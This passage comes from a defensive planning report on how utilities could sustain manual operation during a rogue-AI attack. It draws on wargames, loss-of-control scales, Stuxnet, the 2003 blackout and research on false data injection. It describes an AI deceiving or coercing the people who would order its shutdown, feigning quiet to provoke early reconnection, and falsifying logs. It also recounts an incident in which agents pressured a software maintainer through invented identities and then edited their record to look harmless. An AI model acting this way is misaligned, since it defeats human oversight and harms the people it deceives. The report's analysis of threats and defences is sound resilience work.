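The six steps would not fail independently, because a capable AI can deceive, persuade or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, and it would try to make every step fail at once. Colgan and colleagues therefore treat the AI itself as a common-cause failure and reject estimates that multiply the steps' individual chances of failing. If each step had a 30 percent chance of failing, such an estimate would put the chance of all six failing at 0.3^6, or less than one in a thousand.

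Some evidence suggests that two days would be fast even for a willing company. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the attack was an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. He may well be right, but companies also take time to discover negligence.

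### Working out who is attacking

RAND rehearsed the confused early days of such an attack with people who might have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants across the four runs played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President in a crisis. Seven were current or former senior principals, 10 were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

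In the first round, participants learned of a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second round was set a week later, after the government had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through digital systems around the world and taking over factories, and they had not communicated or revealed any motive.

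The main difficulty in the first round was that the best response depended on the culprit. If China had done it, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since a country can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

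Uncertain attribution lengthens the shutdown time because a government that wrongly blames another country may lose access to the networks where some of the copies are running. It also delays the search for those copies. Threats or diplomacy may stop a government's hackers, but stopping an AI requires finding the computers it runs on and persuading or forcing their owners to switch them off. The owners, and any court they appeal to, will want evidence that the AI is running on their machines. An AI that can falsify its own logs could presumably also leave false evidence pointing to a foreign government.

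The designers wrote the one-week gap into the script, so the exercise does not show how long attribution would take. If attribution did take a week, and the two days in the one-company case started only then, the fallback would have to last 30 days instead of 23. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a different scenario, Societal Warfare, gives some reason to expect delay. It covers seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 about a Chinese influence campaign that escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. This evidence is indirect because the games did not involve a rogue AI.

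Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise found some actions worth taking whoever was responsible. Smith and colleagues list strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Switching to manual operation has the same advantage, because a utility can start running by hand before it knows who is attacking. However, it can't safely end manual operation until it knows.

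Participants also disagreed about involving the public. Some thought civilians might have to help, even by destroying machines that could be dangerous, while others objected that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Participants in every run wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they did not know which ones those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Their requests included backups for critical infrastructure and, in one run, communications that an AI could not have compromised.

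### Emergency plans for a loss of control

Many participants wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Work on such plans has begun but leaves important gaps. In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that governments and developers share no framework for analysing a loss of control and do not agree on the best warning signs. Industry's safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment may also fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

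Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition with detection criteria, tracking of computing resources, and escalation procedures that developers practise regularly. They also want governments to consider making developers report incidents. For a utility, the lack of a shared threshold matters most, because each company has to decide for itself when to start running by hand, and the first to act bears the consequences if the alarm is false.

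The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a scale that could help. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, where control mechanisms have fundamentally broken down, corrective measures do not work and few options for containment remain. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that an AI is strategically concealing what it does.

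A utility could use such a scale to decide when to fill its tanks and cancel leave, well before it has to isolate anything. That would work only if the levels arrived in order and with time between them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, but an AI good at concealment might take the situation from an apparent level 1 to an obvious level 5 in a day. The scale also measures only severity, so a planner would still have to estimate how long the situation would last.

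### Global responses and the damage they would do

Participants in every run of the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to strike back once the second round confirmed a rogue AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND analysis published in November 2025, Vermeer examined the more drastic options.

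Vermeer chose three responses that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed an AI that was spreading around the world, threatened an imminent catastrophe and might be able to survive without people to maintain it. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thought would usually be better when people know where the AI is. His analysis therefore applies to the case where people don't know which machines the AI is running on, and is of little use for the other two cases.

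#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon exploding high above the Earth produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. Vermeer sets out four conditions for using this against an AI. The pulse would have to do enough damage to the AI's hardware, and it would have to harm the AI more than the people fighting it. The United States would need enough suitable weapons. Other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate, even though the explosion would look like a first strike.

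He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold. Windowless metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold, and nobody can know the real effect on modern equipment without setting off such an explosion. The pulse from each explosion would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them.

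Damage from an electromagnetic pulse would be disastrous for a company running its grid by hand. Mechanical handles would survive, but the crew might have nothing left to switch on. Long wires pick up more of the pulse than short ones, and a slower part of the pulse might cause catastrophic damage to power lines and the equipment connected to them. The AI's computers might have thick walls around them. The crews in Ukraine never faced this problem because their transformers and lines were intact.

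#### Internet shutdown

Vermeer considers three ways of shutting down the internet. In one, the largest network companies would stop telling other networks how to reach them, which would make most of the internet unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad. Another, more practical option would be to switch off the servers at the top of the internet's directory, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them American and the rest in allied countries. But stored copies would keep much of the directory working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

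The remaining option is to disconnect undersea cables and the points where networks meet. There are more than 600 active or planned cables and more than a thousand of these points, besides satellites and private links. Vermeer considers complete physical disconnection impossible on any useful timescale, though cutting the busiest connections could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate.

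Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it. People would still have to find the copies and organise the search without the internet. A copy that cannot reach a utility today could do so when the connections return, so the shutdown time would keep running and might well grow.

An internet shutdown would also disrupt industrial control systems, finance, public safety and military operations. A utility that had already isolated its operational technology would suffer less direct harm, but it would still need another way to order fuel, pay its staff and talk to neighbouring companies when all of them had lost the same services.

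#### Specialised counter-AI

The last response is to release other AI tools against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Either would have to break into computers, keep running there and adapt faster than its opponent could remove it.

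A hunter would be hard to keep under human control. The restrictions that make it safe may also make it too weak to win, and Vermeer thinks there may be no design that is both safe and strong enough. Its one advantage would be computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scrounge. Digital vermin might need a built-in off switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI could find the switch and use it.

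Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work and less destructive than the other two responses, but highly speculative. They could still escape control or damage the computers they entered. A utility would then have to check its systems for the tools as well as the hostile program, so rebuilding would take longer. Isolation would, at least in principle, keep out both, so operators of isolated systems would have to clean them themselves.

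None of these responses sets an end date for the unknown-machines case. Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and he excluded any response that would need lengthy international negotiation during the crisis. He thinks governments that had coordinated beforehand might have better options. Until those options exist, a utility should not plan for a shorter fallback on the assumption that somebody will switch off the internet or send in a better AI.

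### Reconnecting too early

Manual operation is expensive and tiring, so a company will want to end it at the first good opportunity. An AI could exploit this by pausing its attack. The screens would look normal, no new intrusions would appear, and customers and ministers would ask why crews were still driving to substations. If the company then reconnected, a surviving copy of the AI could compromise the rebuilt controls and force the company back to manual operation with tired staff and less fuel.

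Such a pause suggests that the AI has gone only if a surviving AI would probably have done something detectable by then. Suppose there is an even chance that a copy survives, and two weeks pass without an attack. If a surviving intruder would stay quiet that long only one time in ten, the chance that one survives falls to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 9 percent. If a patient AI would stay quiet nine times in ten, the chance falls only to 47 percent. The probabilities are invented, but they show why two quiet weeks that would reassure a company after a criminal attack should not reassure it when the intruder may be a patient AI.

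During the Hugging Face attack, the agents' message board suddenly went quiet, though apparently not to mislead anyone. Anyone who took the quiet as a sign that the danger had passed would have relaxed too soon, because OpenAI's agents went on compromising the company's own systems afterwards.

Reconnecting early can also make a plan fail the holding-time test when it would otherwise pass. Suppose that in the cloud case the AI goes quiet on day 10 and everyone believes it has stopped. The company spends 60 days rebuilding and reconnects on day 70, and a surviving copy attacks the same day. If the search now takes 30 days and the second rebuild another 60, the fallback has to last 160 days in all. A company with supplies for 100 days had a 10-day margin under the original plan, but is now 60 days short unless it can restock.

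The best protection is to decide in advance what evidence would justify reconnecting, and not to count silence as evidence. The developer and the cloud providers should be able to account for the copies they know of and explain how they searched for others, using records the AI could not have altered. If the AI is running on unknown machines, they may never be able to do this, and the company would have to rely on its boundary instead.

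A company can also limit the damage if it is wrong by reconnecting a few substations at first, with crews still on site and ready to switch back to local control. It should keep one clean set of software and settings that it never connects to the rebuilt system, in case it has to rebuild again. It should also reconnect while it still has enough fuel and rested staff to go back to manual operation, which means treating the last part of its holding time as a reserve.

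## Checking whether operators can trust readings and instructions

A company with plenty of fuel and rested crews can still fail at manual operation if its staff don't know the true state of the equipment or whose orders to follow. A mistake in the control room is especially serious because it can affect every site.

Staff may face missing data, false data or false instructions. These need different checks because staff notice different things, or nothing at all.

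| Problem | What staff notice | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A blank display, or a value that has stopped changing | The time of the last update, or a call to the site |
| False data | Often nothing, if the values are plausible | A reading that does not pass through the same computers |
| False instructions | An order that sounds routine | Asking the supposed sender by another route |

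Missing data is the easiest problem to deal with if the display goes blank, but if the display keeps showing the last value it received, staff may mistake an old reading for a current one.

### False readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, could produce both false and outdated readings. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an industrial security specialist's study of the code, distinguishes two attacks that most accounts mix up.

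The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Before the attack began, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop. The control-room screens and the software alarms both received the recording, so neither would have shown a problem. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that separate pressure controllers treated any pressure as normal.

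The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges and did not replay earlier readings. One run raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. The next, about a month later, slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop and brought them back up to speed over 50 minutes. During these runs the malware suspended the normal control program, so any screen that displayed the speed would have kept showing the last value, which would have looked right because the speed normally never changes. Langner notes that staff in the hall could have heard the difference if they had taken off their protective headsets.

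Communications of the ACM reports that Stuxnet's replay of recorded readings left the plant's operators unaware of the attack. That is likely, but the code can only establish what the attackers intended. Nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and other faults could explain the plant's troubles in 2009. The better-supported lesson is that a screen and its alarms can fail together, because both depend on the same data.

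### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, alarms failed by accident in the control room of FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio, and the operators did not realise for more than an hour. The blackout that followed affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructs the events of that afternoon.

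| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | A monitoring program at MISO, the regional coordinator, gives a faulty result. It is effectively out of service until 16:04. |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm. |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, calls about a shared line that has tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy has no record of it. |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and a backup takes over. |
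| 14:54 | The backup fails. |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and trips. |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, unaware that the alarms are still frozen. |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and trips. |
| 15:41 | The line AEP called about trips for good, also because of a tree. |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating. |
| 15:46 | It may already be too late to prevent the blackout by cutting off customers. |
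| 16:06 | Another key line fails, and the outages start to spread out of control. |

The backup server failed because the alarm program was still stalled when it was transferred there, which makes this a common-cause failure. Charts on the control-room wall kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement. The inquiry found no sign that any operator noticed.

Most of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting correct data. The operators could have found the failed lines by searching their screens, but they saw no reason to, because they took the absence of alarms to mean all was well. They also received warnings by telephone. AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the earlier trip, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that without an alarm he saw no problem. A nuclear plant reported voltage spikes. Operators rarely passed these clues on to one another, and the room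 had no wall map of the network where the pattern might have stood out.

The inquiry sorted the blackout's causes into four groups. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how weak the local system was, FirstEnergy's staff did not know what was happening on it, the company had let trees grow too close to its lines, and the regional coordinators gave too little help in diagnosing the problem. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the industry reliability body's report, says the causes were decisions by people and organisations, not events such as "the alarm processor failed". The inquiry found no sign of deliberate tampering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

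This was one badly prepared company, so we can't infer from this case how often operators would miss such a failure. But these operators missed it under easier conditions than an AI attack would create. The callers were genuine and their information was mostly right, yet the operators believed screens that showed no alarms. An AI could falsify the screens and also make some of the calls.

### How a grid checks its readings

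The program that failed at MISO was a state estimator, which takes readings from across a grid, works out the network condition that best fits them, and flags readings that don't fit. This works because physical laws relate the readings to one another.

Suppose an intruder has falsified the readings for a water tank. The screen shows an inflow of 100 units an hour, an outflow of 80 and storage rising by 20, but the real inflow is 50, the real outflow is 90 and the tank is losing 40 units an hour. A check that inflow minus outflow equals the change in storage finds nothing wrong, because the three false readings agree. If the intruder had falsified only the inflow, the screen would have shown 100, 90 and −40, and the check would have found a mismatch of 50. If the tank held 400 units at the start, it will be empty after 10 hours, when the screen shows 600. A worker who reads a gauge on the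 tank twice, an hour apart, will see that the level is falling.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same weakness exists in the standard check for power grids. In the simplified model they studied, the readings *z* depend on the unknown state of the grid *x* through

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *H* describes the layout of the network and *e* stands for small meter errors. The estimator finds the best-fitting state, *x̂*, and raises an alarm if the leftover ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖ exceeds a threshold. Now suppose that every reading shifts by exactly the amount that would follow from some change *c* in the state. The readings become *z* + *Hc*, the best fit becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the leftover is

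*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the same as before. The check passes however large *c* is. For the tank, *c* is an extra 50 units of inflow and 10 fewer of outflow, which together change the storage reading by 60, from −40 to +20.

In simulations on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 of them to falsify one chosen quantity. Liu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that such attacks posed no immediate threat. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes often with maintenance and faults and which normally only the control centre knows. The attacker also has to alter the meters, or alter their data on the way to the estimator. Experienced operators might notice something odd, and the simplified model becomes inaccurate for large grids.

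The full equations for a power grid are nonlinear, which helps the defender. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) explains that an attacker who knows the state estimated by the operators' software can still pass the check, but that this estimate is difficult to obtain in practice.

These limits protect a utility much less if the AI is already inside the control centre, because the layout and the estimate are both stored there. Some human intruders have begun collecting this kind of information. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports a 2026 finding by Dragos that several groups have taken configuration files and alarm data from operational technology and are studying how to disrupt physical processes. Attacks with physical effects are still rare; one security vendor counted 57 worldwide in 2025.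 An AI that controlled the operators' screens would not need to defeat the check, because it could let the estimator work correctly and display different results.

Researchers are also looking for better ways to detect false data. CIGRE's *Discussion Meeting Summary SCD2 2026* (2026), from an international association of power-system engineers, says machine learning and rule-based methods have potential but need careful validation under realistic conditions with independent test cases. Until they are validated, a utility should not rely on them in place of a gauge.

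### Independent readings worth keeping

A single trustworthy gauge helps, but it may not reveal the cause of a problem. Suppose the tank's operators can trust only the level gauge, which correctly shows a loss of 40 units an hour. An intruder could display an inflow of 80 and an outflow of 120, which would match the gauge but suggest heavy demand when the real problem is too little inflow. To find the cause, the operators also need a trustworthy reading of either flow, from which they can calculate the other.

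*Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) cites a proof that a power grid operator can rule out undetectable false data only by securing as many well-chosen readings as there are unknown quantities. A large grid may require several hundred. Most companies will protect fewer, and if they choose poorly, most of the system can remain open to falsification even when many meters are secure.

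A company that has to choose among readings should start with the decisions its staff would make by hand. At a substation, staff need to know whether each breaker is open, whether a line is live and how heavily it is loaded. At a waterworks, they need tank levels, pressure and a hand test of the treated water. FirstEnergy had a few charts that bypassed the failed computers and worked all afternoon, but the charts mostly showed the grid's frequency, which was little use for finding a failed line.

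The reading also has to be independent all the way from the equipment to the operator. A dial on a control panel may look analog but get its value from a computer. If Langner is right about the recalibrated sensors at Natanz, a separate controller also gives no protection when the main system can change its settings. New software may accidentally remove this independence. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes a tool that applies an AI model to control-room alarms. Such a tool may well help operators cope with a flood of alarms, but they should keep some readings that don't pass through it.

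Operators can also check their readings with neighbouring companies. AEP could see its own end of the line it shared with FirstEnergy, and it was right when FirstEnergy's screens were wrong. A useful rule would be to send someone to look whenever an outside report contradicts the screen. People on site make mistakes too. A tree-trimming crew that saw one of the 2003 line failures reported it as a different line nearby, which added to the confusion. Labelling equipment clearly and having crews read out the labels would help prevent this.

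The example utility could also make random checks while its screens still work. Suppose 6 of its 60 substations are sending false readings. If crews visit 10 substations chosen at random and compare the panel meters with the control-room screens, they have about a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one of the six. If only one substation is affected, the chance is 17 percent. Staff should draw the sites by lot and keep the list off the computers, because an AI that knew where the crews were going could restore the true readings before they arrived.

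### Voices, messages and orders

Many control rooms use repeat-back for spoken orders. The receiver repeats the order, and the sender confirms or corrects it. If a crew hears "breaker 40" when the dispatcher said "breaker 14", the repetition reveals the mistake. But repeat-back does not prove who is speaking, so an impostor can give a harmful order and confirm it when the crew repeats it.

Staff used to have some protection because they knew their colleagues' voices. Lyu (2025) argues in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that AI voice cloning has crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". BISI, a British think tank, adds in *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* that people expose their voices in public all the time and can't replace them as they would a stolen password. For example, an attacker could take a sample of a dispatcher's voice from a recorded webinar.

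The Verge's *This is what a deepfake voice clone used in a failed fraud* describes a voice-cloning scam attempted in 2020 and notes that earlier ones had persuaded people to move money. That evidence predates the current tools and concerns payments rather than switching orders. A switching order is probably harder to fake convincingly, unless the AI has read the procedures, because it has to fit the state of the network and a procedure the crew knows.

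Research on control-room staff has so far been more useful for designing a test than for predicting its result. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulator training at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which trainers asked operators from four utilities what had changed, what it meant and what would happen next. Managing alarms was a problem, and moving between workstations made it worse. A new 12-hour course will test whether operators can identify the assumptions behind their conclusions, and researchers plan to record which displays operators open after an event and in what order. This work measures awareness and reasoning but doesn't test whether operators would resist impostors. A utility could add cloned voices to a similar exercise and count how many false orders staff obey and how many genuine ones they refuse.

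A crew can check a phoned instruction by hanging up and dialling the control room on a number from a printed list. This call-back is a simple defence against a cawho merely sounds right, but it depends on the telephone network. An AI that could redirect calls might answer the call-back as well, and a telecoms company under attack might not be able to rule that out.

Shared codes do not depend on the network, because the control room and the crews hold matching printed sheets. Each code works once. The codes need to be long because an AI could ring everybody and guess. If it made one guess at a four-digit code with each of the example utility's 120 switching staff, it would have about a 1.2 percent chance of being right at least once. With six digits, the chance falls to about 0.012 percent. The sheet should list a separate code for each action at each substation. Otherwise, an AI that had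 inserted itself into a call could pass on a genuine code with a different order. If somebody photographs a sheet, the company has to replace every copy.

Codes and call-backs have to verify reports as well as orders, because a false report can be as dangerous as a false order. If an AI posing as a crew tells the control room that a line is clear, the dispatcher may make it live while people are still working on it.

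Written orders are easier to check word for word, but an email or a job on a tablet is only as reliable as the computers that carried it. A supervisor can instead hand a crew a signed, printed plan at the depot. Face-to-face confirmation defeats voice cloning if the people know each other. But it is slow over long distances and won't help if the real supervisor is acting on false data.

### The cost of checking

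Checking takes time, and an electrical emergency may leave little. In 2003, AEP asked PJM, its regional coordinator, to arrange 350 megawatts of relief for an overloaded line. Such requests were usually for 25 to 50 megawatts, so operators tried to confirm why this one was so large. The line failed while they were still discussing the request, less than 10 minutes after the loss that had overloaded it. The operators didn't know then that the relief would have made little difference, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found.

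Call-back delays add up during a long manual operation. Suppose the example utility needs 240 switching orders to restore its network, four for each substation, and two dispatchers work in parallel, each taking two minutes per order. The work takes 4 hours, or 10 hours if every order also needs a three-minute call-back. The utility can avoid most of that delay by grouping the orders into 12 printed plans of 20 and making one call-back per plan, which adds only 18 minutes. Crews then follow the plan, using a short code for each order, and call back again only if someone wants to change it.

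An AI could also attack the checks. It could send many obvious fakes until staff became suspicious of every call and ignored a genuine warning. FirstEnergy's operators ignored one even though nobody was trying to deceive them. Aaronson's worry about operators who doubt their own sensors applies equally to operators who doubt their colleagues. A company can limit the damage by setting a time limit for each check and deciding beforehand what staff should do when time runs out.

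Operators who doubt an order can in many cases safely leave the breaker as it is, but waiting is not always safe. In the last half hour before the 2003 blackout, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have stopped it, and nobody did. A rule to cut off customers whenever in doubt would have helped that afternoon, but it would also let an AI cause blackouts just by creating doubt. A better rule would require one independent reading, such as one a crew takes from a panel meter on site, before operators cut off a whole city. For that to work within minutes, the company must already have people at its most important substations.

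## Testing whether staff can be bought, deceived or pressured

A utility that posts crews at its most important substations gets readings that are hard to falsify remotely, but an attacker can still contact the crews. Getting one crew member to open the wrong breaker, or to stay home on the night of an attack, may be easier for a patient AI than fooling a whole control room.

An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with legitimate access to a site, system or procedure, may help an attacker for money or under threat. A loyal employee may help without realising it, because the request looks like ordinary work. An attacker can also hire an outsider for a single task.

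| Who acts | What they think they are doing | Why they may not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Bribed insider | Harm, for money | They want the money |
| Coerced insider | Harm, under threat | They fear exposure or violence |
| Deceived employee | Their job | They see nothing to report |
| Hired outsider | An odd job, or a crime for pay | They want the pay, or see nothing wrong |

A measure that works on one of these people can backfire with another. The prospect of prison may deter someone weighing a bribe, but it has no effect on an employee who believes the shift supervisor asked for help, and it may keep a blackmailed employee from coming forward.

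### Two bribes that failed and one that worked

In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, contacted an acquaintance who worked at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. He then flew to the United States and made several trips to Nevada to win the employee over, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. He wanted the employee to put malware on the company's network so that his group could steal data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid. He offered the employee $1 million, according to Associated Press' *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021), or $500,000, according to MarketBeat (2021). Fortune (2020) reported that the group hoped to extort $4 million. The plot failed because the employee told Tesla, which promptly called the FBI. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty and was sentenced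 to time served, followed by deportation.

In *'You'll never need to work again'*, the BBC journalist Joe Tidy describes an offer he received in July 2025 from someone claiming to speak for Medusa, a criminal group that breaks into companies' systems to extort them. The person offered him 15 percent of any ransom in return for access to his work computer, then raised the offer to 25 percent plus a deposit of half a bitcoin, worth about $55,000. The person expected a ransom in the tens of millions.

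Tidy covers cybercrime and played along only after consulting a senior editor. He had no high-level access to sell. After three days the criminals lost patience and flooded his phone with login requests, hoping he would approve one. He called the BBC's security team, which cut off all his access.

If the $1 million figure for Tesla is right, both groups were ready to give up a quarter of the ransom. A criminal group has to make a profit, so it can't pay an insider more than it expects to extort. A rogue AI seeking control is limited only by its budget. A large organisation of expert-level AI copies, with an assumed $1 billion, could offer $1 million to each of the example utility's 120 switching staff and spend at most 12 percent of its money. Late-2026 agents, with an assumed $1 million, could buy one person at that price.

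Other insiders have agreed for money. Tidy notes that a few days before Medusa's message, news came from Brazil that police had arrested an IT worker for selling his login details to hackers. Police said the sale led to a bank losing $100 million. Payments are a kind of infrastructure, but the case is only partial evidence about how a field crew would act. Selling a password is quick and can feel remote from its consequences, unlike opening a breaker by hand while colleagues are working on the line.

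The person who contacted Tidy also claimed that insiders had helped Medusa attack a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider. Nobody has confirmed this, and a recruiter has an incentive to exaggerate. Still, we know about the two failed bribes because the targets spoke up, and a successful bribe may never become public. We therefore can't estimate from these two cases how often employees refuse.

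### Coercion and false authority

Ukraine's security service, the SSU (2026), says that Russian operatives posed as Ukrainian police and security officers to get people to commit arson and other attacks, and that the authorities uncovered dozens of such attempts in 2026 alone. Another SSU warning says that some callers threatened people with prosecution for invented offences. These claims come from one side in a war, but the pattern matters to a utility because victims may believe they are legally required to obey and keep quiet.

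Blackmail can also start with something the victim really did. The Kyiv Independent reports that recruiters commonly blackmail teenagers into serious tasks using smaller ones they have already done, or private photographs from hacked phones. An employee who once did a stranger a small favour could be blackmailed in a similar way. A company can make this less effective by promising in advance to be lenient with anyone who reports a minor breach before it leads to a bigger one.

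### How Russia hires saboteurs in Europe

Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is probably the best available guide to how an AI could use low-level human agents. Like an AI, Russia's intelligence services have few people of their own there and have to work through strangers.

*More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by the Netherlands-based counter-terrorism research centre ICCT, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, involving 172 known perpetrators. About 95 percent of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive, even for nearly all of those who sympathised with the Kremlin. In *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, an account of an expert workshop by the British think tank RUSI, a former Polish intelligence officer estimated that money was the main driver in about 95 percent of recruitment cases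 in Poland.

The sums are small compared with the Tesla offer.

| Task or recruit | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | A few dollars | RUSI |
| Installing a camera | $400 | RUSI |
| People who travelled abroad for one operation | Mostly a few hundred euros | ICCT |
| Three saboteurs linked to Russian military intelligence | About $1,000 each | RUSI |
| Committed supporters of the Kremlin | Often several thousand euros | ICCT |
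| Serious crimes such as murder | Up to $10,000 offered | RUSI |

Some recruits got nothing, and an 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius received a used car instead of the promised €10,000. Sending two people to each of the example utility's substations would take 120 people. At $1,000 each, they would cost $120,000, which even late-2026 agents could afford. Finding 120 people who would agree, turn up and keep quiet would be much harder.

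*Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) summarises a Leiden University study of 145 agents, most of them men and typically in their mid-thirties. Intelligence officers worked through handlers and intermediaries, so an arrested agent could say little about the sponsor. More than a third of the agents took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in several countries. The full study, *Russia's low-level agents*, adds that careless security by Russian officers still exposed some of these links.

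That rate of reuse is a reason to doubt the popular term "disposable agents". The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the term diverts attention from still unidentified agents who are moving on to more complex tasks. All these counts also leave out people who were never found, and the most careful agents are probably overrepresented among them.

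OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) recounts how journalists posed as a fictional Estonian land surveyor in 2024 and answered an online advertisement for saboteurs. Within a short exchange, the recruiter offered $10,000 per mission. Four of the five European security agencies that saw the transcript said it closely resembled real cases. Indrek Kannik, who runs an Estonian defence research centre, called the method "trash fishing" because few approaches succeed but each costs almost nothing.

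Plots that got as far as an attack succeeded much more often. Vlasenko (2025), in *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe*, reports that of 110 known incidents up to July 2025, the perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21. That 81 percent success rate is probably too high, because security services often keep foiled plots secret. MOST (2026) gives official figures for Ukraine of more than 300 incidents in 2026, of which the authorities prevented 84. A utility can't rely on the police to stop most attacks, even in a country on high alert.

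Estonia arrested more than a dozen people accused of taking orders from Russian services, and by September 2024 courts had convicted nine and were trying another eight. In Ukraine, the authorities detained more than 600 people over 18 months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). But an arrest after the event doesn't repair a transformer, and an AI that has paid a stranger a few hundred dollars loses little when that person is caught.

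An AI could probably run such a system on a larger scale. The account that replied to the invented surveyor was called a bot, but a person seems to have written most of its messages, which would limit how many conversations it could hold. An AI could hold thousands, in any language. But approaching more people would also give more people something to report, and whether that helps the defenders depends on how many of them report it.

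### AI agents that approach and hire people

The UK's AI Security Institute has seen an AI agent put pressure on a real person without anyone telling it to. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, with seven models. Testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

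In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then used several invented online identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. Scientific American also reported both details. Another person suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated test environment.

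AISI found no resulting harm and urges caution in interpreting the result. Some tasks were set up incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the exercise to succeed, but it also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. Nobody had told it not to deceive people. The investigators could not establish when it understood that the people were real.

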